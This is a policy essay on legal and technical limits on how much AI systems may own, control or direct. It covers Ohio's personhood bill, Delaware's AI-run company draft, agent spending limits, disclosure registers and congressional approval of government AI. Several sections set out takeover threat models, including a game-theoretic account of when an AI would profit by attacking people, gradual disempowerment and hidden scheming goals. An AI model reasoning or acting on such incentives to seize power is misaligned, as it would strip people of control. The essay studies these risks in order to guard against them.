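In September 2025, Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative in Ohio, introduced a bill that would limit both what AI systems may own and what offices they may hold. Evans (2025) reports in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that Claggett wants Ohio law to draw a bright line between people and machines before AI is part of everyday life. The bill's main aim is to stop companies from blaming their software when something goes wrong.

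The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from being legal persons or serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company, and would void any such appointment. It would not recognise AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including bank accounts and digital assets. It would also bar AI systems from marrying. This has some bearing on power because a spouse can make financial and medical decisions, as the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Evans.

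Since the AI system can own nothing, the bill would assign everything "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". This is sensible when an AI agent earns money in an online account that nobody claims, because a court would still have someone to tax or sue. But the three roles can belong to different people. Suppose a software supplier built the freight company's system, the company deploys it and a contractor runs it. A court would presumably leave the fuel account with the company, but the wording would also fit the supplier and the contractor. The rule is stranger still for a pension managed by an automated fund, because the fund's operator runs the system but the saver owns the money.

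The bill's broad definition of AI makes this worse. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University told lawmakers that it would cover spellcheckers and GPS navigation, and TechNet, an industry group that opposes the bill, made a similar complaint. Alexander and Simon (2025) also call the bill overbroad in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*. Claggett has promised to tighten the definition.

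The clause containing the word "controlling" only withholds legal recognition, so it limits an AI system's title but not its power. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary, lists "controller" among the statuses that an AI system may not have. If the freight company's system moves money every day, a court would treat the company as the controller, and the system could go on moving money. The ban on office has the same gap. "Serve" could cover a system that does a manager's work without the job title, but the bill's stated consequence is a void appointment, and the freight company never appointed its system to anything.

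Another clause comes closer to addressing actual control, as it would require whoever deploys or operates an AI system to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" if its output could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Failure to supervise could count as negligence. But a negligence claim usually requires that someone was harmed, and managers who sign fuel orders without reading them harm nobody as long as the fuel arrives. The clause also doesn't specify what to measure or set a threshold, so growing delegation would not trigger anything.

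The bill ties these caps to a declaration that AI systems are not sentient. Claggett defends the declaration on religious grounds, arguing that only humans bear God's image. A cap on power does not need the declaration, because a system can direct a budget equally well whether or not it is sentient.

The bill has stalled. The Ohio Legislature lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page shows no committee report or House vote. Trau (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for any AI rules. Ohio bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislature, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

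### States that have passed similar laws

At least four states had denied AI systems legal personhood by late 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* page shows no action after 21 April and no enactment. Support crosses party lines, and James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Democrat in Kentucky announced a similar bill in September.

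These laws are narrower than Ohio's bill. Idaho's and Utah's laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" in the state's code. This keeps an AI system out of a post only where another rule reserves that post for a person. The sponsors did have such posts in mind, as the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robots that companies had named as chief executives and a candidate in Wyoming who tried to run an AI system for public office.

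### Why owning nothing does not limit control

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires employees. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can run, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A ban on AI ownership would change nothing there as long as a person or company owns the stock and the accounts. A ban on AI managers might require the owners to name a person as manager, but Luna would still run the shop if that person approved whatever it proposed.

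Company law makes this easy to arrange, because a company is already a legal person and an AI system can direct its property without being one. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but it has no such rule for the managers of limited liability companies. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) cites the argument, from a 2023 paper in *Science*, that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI system from running a company.

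Delaware may soon openly permit AI agents to run companies. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage each AIC under state supervision for a trial period. The company could buy and sell property, take on debts and go to court at the agent's direction. It would have a single human or corporate member. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by 19 November 2026. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the draft in October.

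Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai and co-wrote the *Science* paper, argued for the AIC in Fortune (2026) on the grounds that a legal identity makes an AI system's conduct visible and traceable and gives courts a defined party to hold liable for damages. The argument has some force, because an auditor at the freight company has to work out which payments the AI system really decided, whereas everything in an AIC's accounts would be under AI direction by definition. A regulator could add up the accounts of all the AICs and cap the total.

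But the count would include only companies that chose the new form. An owner with something to hide could put an AI system in charge of an ordinary company, which the law already seems to allow. The draft also weakens the promise of accountability. Quinn reports that many of the records AICs give to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Spotlight Delaware adds that the draft seeks to shield owners from liability for what the AI does.

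A cap on power therefore has to apply to whatever AI systems direct, no matter who legally owns it. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) comes closer to this by recommending that natural persons (human beings) control AI systems. Such a rule would cover the freight company and Andon Market as well as an AIC. It would also need a way to detect when human approval is only nominal.

### How spending limits work

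A spending limit applies to any money an AI system uses, regardless of who owns the money. Payment companies have needed such limits because banks need evidence that a customer meant to pay. When someone buys a train ticket online, their click is that evidence, but if an AI agent buys the ticket, the bank needs something else. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are instructions the customer signs with a cryptographic key.

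At the freight company, such a limit could work as follows. On Monday a manager signs a mandate that lets the routing system buy diesel from three named suppliers, for up to $5,000 in total, until Friday evening. The system attaches the mandate to each order. The payment provider checks that the manager signed it and that nobody has altered its terms. It also checks the supplier's name, the amount left and the expiry time. If any check fails, the provider blocks the payment.

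Software can refuse a payment at once, much faster than an audit can respond, so the cap can be set almost at the danger level.

Permissions can limit actions that cost nothing. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task requires. The routing system could read the order book and reserve fuel, but it could not open the payroll, read applicants' files or change its own limits. Its access would end with the task. If the system could start other agents, their limits should come out of its own. With $5,000 left, it could give two agents $2,500 each, but not $5,000 each.

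Computing power needs a cap too, because an AI system with more processors can run more copies of itself. Cloud companies can set a quota on what each account rents. The spending limit also has to cover cloud services, since a system allowed to spend freely on them can get around the quota by opening another account.

These controls enforce a limit well, but people still set the limit. Suppose the system runs short one week and the manager raises the mandate to $8,000. If the manager renews it every Monday without reading the list of purchases, the approval is a formality, and the payment provider cannot detect this. A rule could require a second person to approve any increase, or a higher authority to approve increases above a yearly total. The freight company might also let mandates expire without automatic renewal, so that continuing to delegate takes some effort.

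### One operator with thousands of agents

Suppose an operator runs 5,000 agents and each may spend $2,000 a day. No agent exceeds its limit, but together they can spend $10 million a day. The operator may run that many agents because it has many customers, although some operators would split up their activity to stay under a cap.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses the economics of this problem for companies that AI systems run, in a paper whose abstract appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can spread their business over many entities with little money in each. A rule that requires each entity to hold some capital then becomes ineffective, because a victim can collect only from the small entity that caused the harm. Many of the entities may also run on the same model, so a single defect can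 make them all fail at once.

A defect shared by all of the 5,000 agents can cause a much larger loss in one day than independent failures, even with the same limit on each agent. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance on any day of wasting its whole $2,000. The average loss is $100,000 a day whether the agents fail independently or together. If they fail independently, about 50 fail each day and almost never more than 80, so the worst days cost around $160,000. If they all fail together, the operator loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $10 million on the other day.

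The same reasoning applies to power. If 5,000 agents share a tendency to prefer suppliers that also use AI, they can push a market in one direction without communicating, even though each makes only small purchases. A limit on each agent would not address this. An operator-wide cap would cover the $10 million, but not the combined spending of a hundred separate operators whose agents run on one model. Only the model's developer, or an authority that collected figures from all the operators, could calculate that total.

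Zucca proposes adding up liability across entities under common control. Developers would also be liable for defects in their models and have to hold capital to pay for the harm. Capital rules alone may do little to prevent rare failures. Insurance regulation, for example, uses a 99.5 per cent standard, roughly enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 300 years could fall outside that calculation. Zucca's remedies deal with who pays for harm, so they would not stop AI systems from gaining power without causing harm. A cap on power could likewise add up spending across entities under common control.

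### The case for AI property rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that denying property to AI systems could make people less safe when those systems can carry out long plans and have goals that conflict with people's. People can shut down or retrain such a system, but it may be able to disempower them first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the people's payoff first.

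| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack the AI | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The people face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein think that law can change these incentives. They expect a right against needless harm, like the protection some animals have, to do little, and instead propose the basic rights that corporations already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. An AI system that could sell its work and keep the pay would gain a little from each deal and could expect more deals to follow. Its customers would gain too. An attack by either side would end the trade, much as war between countries ends commerce that both value.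 Without property rights, contracts would be worth little to the AI system because it could not rely on keeping what it earned. Under Ohio's bill, all its earnings would belong to someone else, so it would have nothing to lose by breaking the law.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest while an attack would probably fail. Suppose trade is worth R a year to the AI system and complete control would be worth W. An attack succeeds with probability p, and failure leaves the system with nothing. Trading is better for the system as long as R > p × W. If R is 3 and W is 5, trade is better until the chance of success reaches 60 per cent. A more capable system would have a higher p, and R might fall if the system no longer needed much that people sell. A cap on property would also lower R. If it cut R to 2, an attack would become worthwhile at 40 per cent. Anyone persuaded by the argument should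 therefore want a cap high enough to leave AI systems a substantial stake.

This argument concerns unlawful seizures of power. An AI system could honour every contract for thirty years and come to own half of a country's freight companies. The peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for would have held, but people would have lost control of the industry. That outcome fits Kulveit and colleagues' worry about gradual disempowerment.

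Hoel and Aguirre see AI rights as a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that disempowers people, and they count companies run only by machines as a step in that direction. The history of corporations gives this some support. SAN traces corporate personhood in America to an 1886 Supreme Court case about a railroad and notes that corporations' rights have grown since. Owning property could help AI systems gain rights faster, because an owner can pay lawyers and lobbyists to seek them. However, legislatures still tax corporations and courts still break them up. Corporations also have human shareholders, which an AI system that owned itself would not have.

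Property rights would also need an owner that a court could identify. If a model runs as thousands of copies, lawmakers would have to decide whether each copy can hold its own property. If it can, a cap on each owner would fail in the same way as a spending limit on each agent.

### What caps cost

Caps have costs even if AI systems never seek power. Suppose a freight company spends $50 million a year, and its AI system saves 4 cents on every dollar the system directs. The company would save $2 million if the system directed the whole budget, but only $400,000 if a cap limited it to 20 per cent of spending. The $1.6 million difference is more than the company's annual profit would be if it earned 3 cents for each dollar it spent. A rival in a state without the cap could charge lower prices.

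Supporters of the AIC point out that people also resisted the modern corporation before it spread. A cap set too early could block a useful form of business without anyone noticing the loss. President Trump made a related complaint about state-by-state rules in his executive order of December 2025, which SAN quotes. He warned that fifty different regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

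How easily companies can escape a cap depends on what it applies to. American states generally let the state where a company is registered decide who may manage it. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so an Ohio ban on AI managers might not reach many large companies that operate in Ohio. A company can also move its registration to another state by filing paperwork. Spending limits that banks and card networks enforce are harder to avoid, because the company would have to find other ways to pay and others willing to accept them. If more countries adopted the same caps, companies would have fewer places to move to avoid them.

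### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The effect of title bans is the easiest to study. Researchers could compare how much AI-directed spending goes unexamined by any person at similar companies in Tennessee and a neighbouring state without a ban. If ownership and control are as separate as Andon Market suggests, the ban should make almost no difference. A clear slowdown in delegation in Tennessee would suggest that denying AI systems legal status changes how managers treat them.

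Salib and Goldstein's argument needs evidence about how AI systems behave. Experimenters could give some agents accounts that are theirs to keep and use, give others nothing, and then offer both groups a chance to take more by breaking the rules. The argument would gain support if agents with a stake broke the rules less often, especially when breaking them was likely to succeed. It would lose support if the stake made no difference, or if agents kept the rules only until they were strong enough to win. Even if the results supported the argument, the agents might have behaved well because they recognised the test.

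Gradual accumulation would take longer to study. Delaware's trial could show whether AI-run companies keep reinvesting and gain a growing share of their markets, whether their human members ever overrule them, and what the companies do when a member tries. It could also show whether the companies earn enough to justify the risk. But companies that volunteer for state supervision may behave better than the rest, and if the exemption from the freedom of information law survives, outside researchers may not see many of the records they need.

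## Compulsory disclosure of AI influence

No one can enforce a cap on how much AI systems direct without knowing the current amount, and most organisations have no duty to disclose it. Compulsory disclosure would give people outside the organisation a dated public record that they could use to object, sell their shares or press for a cap, though it would not by itself stop organisations from delegating to AI systems.

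Such a record would help uneasy outsiders act together, because everyone who reads a public filing knows that others can read it too. It would also preserve a baseline when management changes. New managers who arrive in year four may take the current level of delegation for granted, but the filing from year one would still show how much the company delegated then.

A law can require AI influence to be disclosed to the person an AI system addresses, usually through a label, or in a public register. Each label describes a single message, so labels can reveal a gradual accumulation of power only if someone counts them. Suppose the freight company's system writes a monthly briefing for the board, and each briefing is labelled "AI-generated". By the end of year three the directors have seen thirty-six identical labels, while the share of spending that the system directs and nobody examines has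 risen from nothing to 20 per cent. If the company had to file that share in the register every quarter, anyone could see the rise.

### Labels under European law

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, mainly requires labels. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. AI providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

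By mid-November, 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to comply (European Commission, 2026). But Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Those rules would require, for example, human oversight of AI systems that rank job applicants.

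Article 50 would barely affect the freight company, because its fuel orders have no reader to inform and the board's briefing is not a publication. Publishers are also exempt from labelling text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided that someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories of the code promise to maintain policies for this review. Even with such a policy, an editor could approve everything unread, and text that no person has checked would then go unlabelled.

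### Whether a label weakens persuasion

Labels might still slow the growth of AI influence if people discounted what they knew a machine had written. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message in favour of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the messages, one for each of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told a random third of participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

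The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by an estimated 0.11 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label is therefore unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than a fifth. Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so they had not overlooked it.

Other research seems to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. The survey also covers studies that found little or no penalty. Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured, because people can think poorly of an argument and still move towards its conclusion. The word "expert" in Gallegos and colleagues' label may also have offset some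 distrust of AI.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used a plainer label and a live conversation. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of sixty policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot behaved the same way towards everyone, and only the on-screen notice differed.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support (points out of 100) |
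|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot's output as AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim | 6.3 |

Almost everyone in all three groups already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. Reading the instructions was more informative and halved the effect. People who had read the instructions also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which is the kind of reaction disclosure needs to provoke.

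A law requiring operators to disclose the goals they give an AI system would therefore do more than Article 50's notice. But it would rely on operators to report truthfully, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the notices. The law also wouldn't reveal a scheming system's hidden goal or a slow drift into dependence, because neither would appear in anyone's instructions.

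Even an explicit warning that a video is fake may not eliminate the video's influence. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. The deepfakes still influenced viewers who had read beforehand that the videos were fake.

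### Counting AI campaign videos

Researchers at Wesleyan University found 220 videos that American campaigns had made at least partly with AI before the 2026 midterm elections, and more than 70 per cent of them had no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

Much of this was probably legal. More than thirty states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but the most common kind requires a disclaimer only on deepfakes. A campaign that uses an AI-generated handshake in place of stock footage may not have to disclose it. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclosures to this patchwork of state laws.

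The true share without disclosure may be higher still. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for AI visuals. Searching for disclaimers finds labelled videos more easily than unlabelled ones.

The repeated counts are more useful than the labels for spotting accumulation. The researchers, who in effect built a small register by hand, found 33 ads by May, 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October. Spending on the ads rose from just under $80 million to $137 million in the last five weeks of that period, whereas the researchers detected less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign. Europe's machine-readable marks could make such counting easier, because software could search for them and estimate how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. That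 share is one of the cultural indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

### How complete government registers are

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, five times as many as in 2023.

Sources disagree about how fast the list is growing. Brookings puts the rise since 2024 at 69 per cent. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 105 per cent, from 1,757 uses to 3,611, using figures from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which publishes the inventory. Brookings' percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130, so the two sources start from different totals, perhaps because some agencies filed late. The number of uses doubles about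 every 12 months on OMB's figures and about every 16 on Brookings'. Anyone setting a threshold would need to know which rate is right.

Agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeals for each "high-impact" use, but Brookings finds that the entries for more than 85 per cent of those in operation lack some of the required information. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog on government spending, had already recommended in an earlier audit that fifteen agencies complete or correct their inventories.

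The definition of high-impact has also narrowed. In 2024 agencies had to flag AI systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes, but in 2025 they had to flag only those that serve as "the principal basis" for them. Of the flagged uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept their status and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. For more than half of those 32, agencies explained that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. The older wording is much better for tracking the gradual accumulation of power. A system that sorts threats for an FBI field office strongly affects which ones agents pursue, yet the agency can truthfully say that the agents' own judgement is the principal basis for those decisions.

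Other features of the inventory would hide growing reliance on AI even if every agency filled it in perfectly. It leaves out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed. Some entries have no permanent identifier, so researchers must match them by name from year to year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so a chatbot that thousands of officials consult could appear as a single line.

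A deeper problem is that the inventory counts uses, so a tool that summarises meetings and a tool that screens every benefit claim each count as one. If officials stop checking the second tool's decisions, the total stays the same. To track power, a register would need to record quantities for each tool, such as how many decisions it makes a month and what fraction a person examined. It would also need more frequent updates. OMB published the 2025 inventory in April 2026, and if uses double every year, the true number will be about twice the published one by the following spring.

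Britain's register is smaller and, within narrow limits, more complete. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) gives public bodies a template for explaining how and why they use algorithmic tools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 125 published records. Government departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March that year. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers, although the ATRS is mandatory for many of them. The UK government's *Working in the open* nevertheless describes the result as "a full picture" of central government services. Tools that departments adopted after March 2025, or failed to identify, could be missing.

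### The 5 per cent rule for shareholders

American securities law has a disclosure threshold that Congress designed to expose investors who were gradually gaining control of a company. An investor could once build up a stake and reveal it only when the other owners could no longer do much about it. The Williams Act of 1968 required anyone who acquired more than 10 per cent of a listed company's voting shares to make a public filing. Congress lowered the threshold to 5 per cent in 1970.

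The filing gives the buyer's identity, the size of the stake, the source of the money and any plans to change or take over the company. Nobody controls a company with 5 per cent of its votes. An investor needs more than 50 per cent to be certain of outvoting everyone else, so a stake at the threshold would have to grow more than tenfold to guarantee control. Early disclosure gives the board time to find a rival bidder and lets shareholders hold out for a better price. The rule doesn't delay any purchases, whereas merger notification holds up a deal while officials examine it.

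The law counts shares as belonging to whoever has the power to vote or sell them, even if someone else holds legal title or the power comes through an arrangement with another person. It also counts shares that a person has the right to acquire within sixty days. Ohio's bill on AI ownership covers only legal title.

Investors who act together count as one. If three funds own 3 per cent each and agree to vote as a bloc, they together own 9 per cent and must file. This is an aggregation rule, which adds up related small items so that no one can avoid a threshold by splitting them. The agreement need not be in writing, and courts can infer it from what the funds do. But three funds that vote alike without coordinating are not a group.

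In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) shortened the time buyers have to file from ten days to five business days. Suppose an investor buys 1 per cent of a company every trading day and goes from 5 to 6 per cent on a Monday. The investor could hold 14 per cent by the old deadline, Thursday of the following week, but 11 per cent by the new one, the following Monday. After that, the investor must report any material change, such as a further 1 per cent, within two business days, so later filings track the stake as it changes.

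The SEC argued that the ten-day limit dated from 1968 and no longer suited the speed of modern markets. Shareholders who sold before the disclosure did not know about a large buyer. When Elon Musk disclosed a stake of about 9 per cent in Twitter in 2022, eleven days late, the share price rose 27 per cent that day. The SEC later sued, alleging that the delay had let Musk underpay other shareholders by at least $150 million.

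Early disclosure also has a drawback. Activist investors make money by buying into badly run companies cheaply and pressing for changes, and they objected that a shorter deadline would make this less profitable. The SEC first proposed five calendar days, then settled on five business days.

### A similar rule for AI

A version for AI influence could copy most of this design. Its figures are illustrative.

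| Part | Shareholding rule | Rule for AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Votes that a person can direct | Spending that AI systems direct and no person has examined |
| Threshold | More than 5 per cent of a company's voting shares | More than 5 per cent of an organisation's spending |
| Who files | The buyer | The organisation that uses the systems |
| What counts together | Holdings of people who agree to act together | All systems that share a model or an operator |
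| Unused power | Shares the buyer may acquire within sixty days | Money the systems may still spend without examination |
| Purpose | The buyer's plans for the company | The instructions the systems follow |
| Deadline | Five business days after the purchase | Five business days after a monthly count |

At the freight company, separate agents might buy fuel, book repairs and hire temporary drivers, each directing 2 per cent of spending. None reaches 5 per cent alone, but if they all run on one model, the company must file for their combined 6 per cent. The rule should not require proof of an agreement between the agents, because copies of one model can act alike without communicating. If the share doubles every six months, the filing would give lenders and the drivers' union about ten months' notice before it reaches 20 per cent, the level at which the board has promised to freeze delegation.

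Developers should file as well, because one model may serve much of an industry, but their threshold would have to be lower than the 5 per cent set for companies. Suppose sixty of a hundred equally large freight companies let the same model direct 4 per cent of their spending. None of them would file, although the model directs 2.4 per cent of the industry's spending. The industry's share is an average, so it cannot exceed the share at the most dependent company. A 5 per cent threshold for developers would therefore add nothing to the company filings, whereas a threshold of 1 or 2 per cent would reveal cases like this one. Developers would need spending figures from their customers to apply it, and some customers would resist because rivals could learn how they operate. Confidential filings would protect them, but only the regulator could then act on the detail.

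### Where the comparison fails

A company has a known number of votes, and a majority of them gives its holder well-understood powers. Influence is harder to measure, and nobody knows how much reliance on an AI system would give it comparable power. A register based on payments would also miss a system that only gives advice.

A share purchase also has a date, which starts the clock on the disclosure deadline. No transaction marks the point at which the freight company's system gains control, because staff gradually stop reading the batches they approve. The company would have to check regularly whether its staff still read what they approve, and then admit publicly that some approvals meant little. A regulator can check an investor's trades against the broker's records, but would struggle to prove that a manager signed without reading.

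The biggest difference is who wants to respond. Directors who may lose their posts and shareholders who may lose money have every reason to study a hostile buyer's filings. The freight company's directors, however, chose the AI system and profit from it. This may help explain why the government tightened the shareholding rule in 1970 and again in 2023, but narrowed the definition of high-impact AI after one year. An AI register would need readers with something to lose, such as lenders, insurers, customers and unions. They would also need to read at least some filings themselves, since an AI system that summarised the register could influence their conclusions.

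Public disclosure could even encourage delegation to AI systems. A manager who learns that competitors let AI systems direct 30 per cent of their spending may decide that 10 per cent is too little. The register would then speed up the delegation it recorded, unless crossing a threshold also required someone to act.

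## Automatic review when delegation reaches a set level

Under an automatic review, once delegation reaches a set level, a person or body other than the one delegating must examine it, and the rule states what happens if the examiner does nothing. The freight company's tripwire met neither requirement. The staff who had thirty days to re-examine the AI system's decisions would be checking their own approvals, and nobody had decided what would happen if they missed the deadline.

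### If the reviewer does nothing

Most reviewers have more cases than time, so most cases are settled by default, with the outcome that applies when nobody decides. Suppose a company's departments make 100 requests a year to hand more decisions to AI systems, and the reviewer has time to decide ten and refuses five of them. Then 95 requests go ahead if they succeed unless the reviewer objects, but only five go ahead if they fail unless the reviewer approves.

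American law uses the permissive default for large mergers. Companies notify the government, usually wait thirty days, and may then complete the deal if officials have not acted. Officials demand more information in roughly 2 per cent of cases, which does not prove that they are neglecting their job, since most of the other deals are probably harmless. Arms exports are a more telling example. The president must notify Congress of large sales, which go ahead after 15 or 30 days unless Congress passes a resolution against them. The president can veto that resolution. Congress has never stopped a sale this way, even in 2019, when majorities in both houses voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

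The strict default applies to new medicines in the United States, where a manufacturer cannot sell one until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Waiting costs manufacturers money, so in 1992 they accepted fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. A strict default gives applicants a reason to help the reviewer finish, while they would benefit from keeping quiet under a permissive one. The fees also made the agency partly dependent on the companies it reviews, and an AI reviewer funded the same way would have the same problem.

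A business can keep operating under a strict default. The freight company's system could keep the work it already has but take on nothing more until an outside auditor reports. If the auditor never reports, delegation stays where it is. The freeze would have to cover the amounts the system controls as well as its tasks, because its fuel budget could otherwise double without any new permission.

### A ban until Congress approves

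O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a strict default for the US government. O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants have reasons to resist a president who abuses power, because they have their own values and can go to prison for breaking the law. An AI system built to obey would have neither reason, and a single system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. The Senate confirms only the most senior officials, because vetting every employee would leave it little time for anything else. One bad clerk can do only limited harm, but if a few AI systems replace nearly all the clerks, in O'Keefe's view, their design matters at least as much as the choice of department head.

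Congress would first name "Protected Use Cases", areas where abuse would threaten the constitutional order and remedies afterwards would come too late. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. One example is a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to spot possible crimes, then obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It might find thousands of real crimes, but a malicious government could also use it to target opponents and spare friends, and defendants rarely prove such selective prosecution.

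The law would then ban AI in these areas unless Congress had authorised it. Two exemptions would apply from the start. One would cover types of system that seem unlikely to displace officials on a destabilising scale, perhaps including "narrow" AI built for limited tasks. The other would cover development and testing, since an agency cannot describe a system to Congress before it has built a prototype.

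For anything else, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal describing the model, its safeguards and test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes are allowed. After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill approving that one deployment. The approval could expire on a set date, or lapse if the agency broke a condition. Officials who wilfully used an unapproved system, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

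The ban depends on the kind of use, but O'Keefe also suggests that Congress could limit the scale of a deployment and raise the limit as it gains confidence. Such a limit would matter most for gradual accumulation of power. For example, Congress might approve a system for fifty investigators and require a new vote before expanding it to five hundred.

### Whether a gridlocked Congress could do this

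The main objection O'Keefe raises to the plan is that Congress is polarised, unpopular and slow, and might cripple the government by failing to approve useful systems. Part of the reply is that early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their daily rations, and that today's Congress still involves itself in large defence purchases. O'Keefe also wants a Congressional AI Research Office, with permanent technical staff who could question an agency's tests, run their own and examine classified systems on secure computers. Each party would have its own experts, alongside some shared ones. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected.

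This answers the worry about competence better than the worry about gridlock, and O'Keefe concedes that such resources probably won't wake Congress from its "current slumber". Federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. If one in twenty needed its own approval, Congress would face 180 bills, but it passed fewer than 300 laws in total in 2023 and 2024. Party leaders would be tempted to put all 180 into the annual defence bill, and most members would then approve systems they had never examined.

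Even so, gridlock is a tolerable failure for this rule. When Congress does nothing, people go on doing the work, which may be slow and expensive but leaves power where it was. Congress could also commit to voting by a fixed date, as it has done for trade agreements, so that a committee chairman could not keep a request from reaching a vote. The ban protects least when the president's party controls both houses, because the president could then win approval for almost anything. Expiry dates on approvals would help by forcing a later Congress to vote again.

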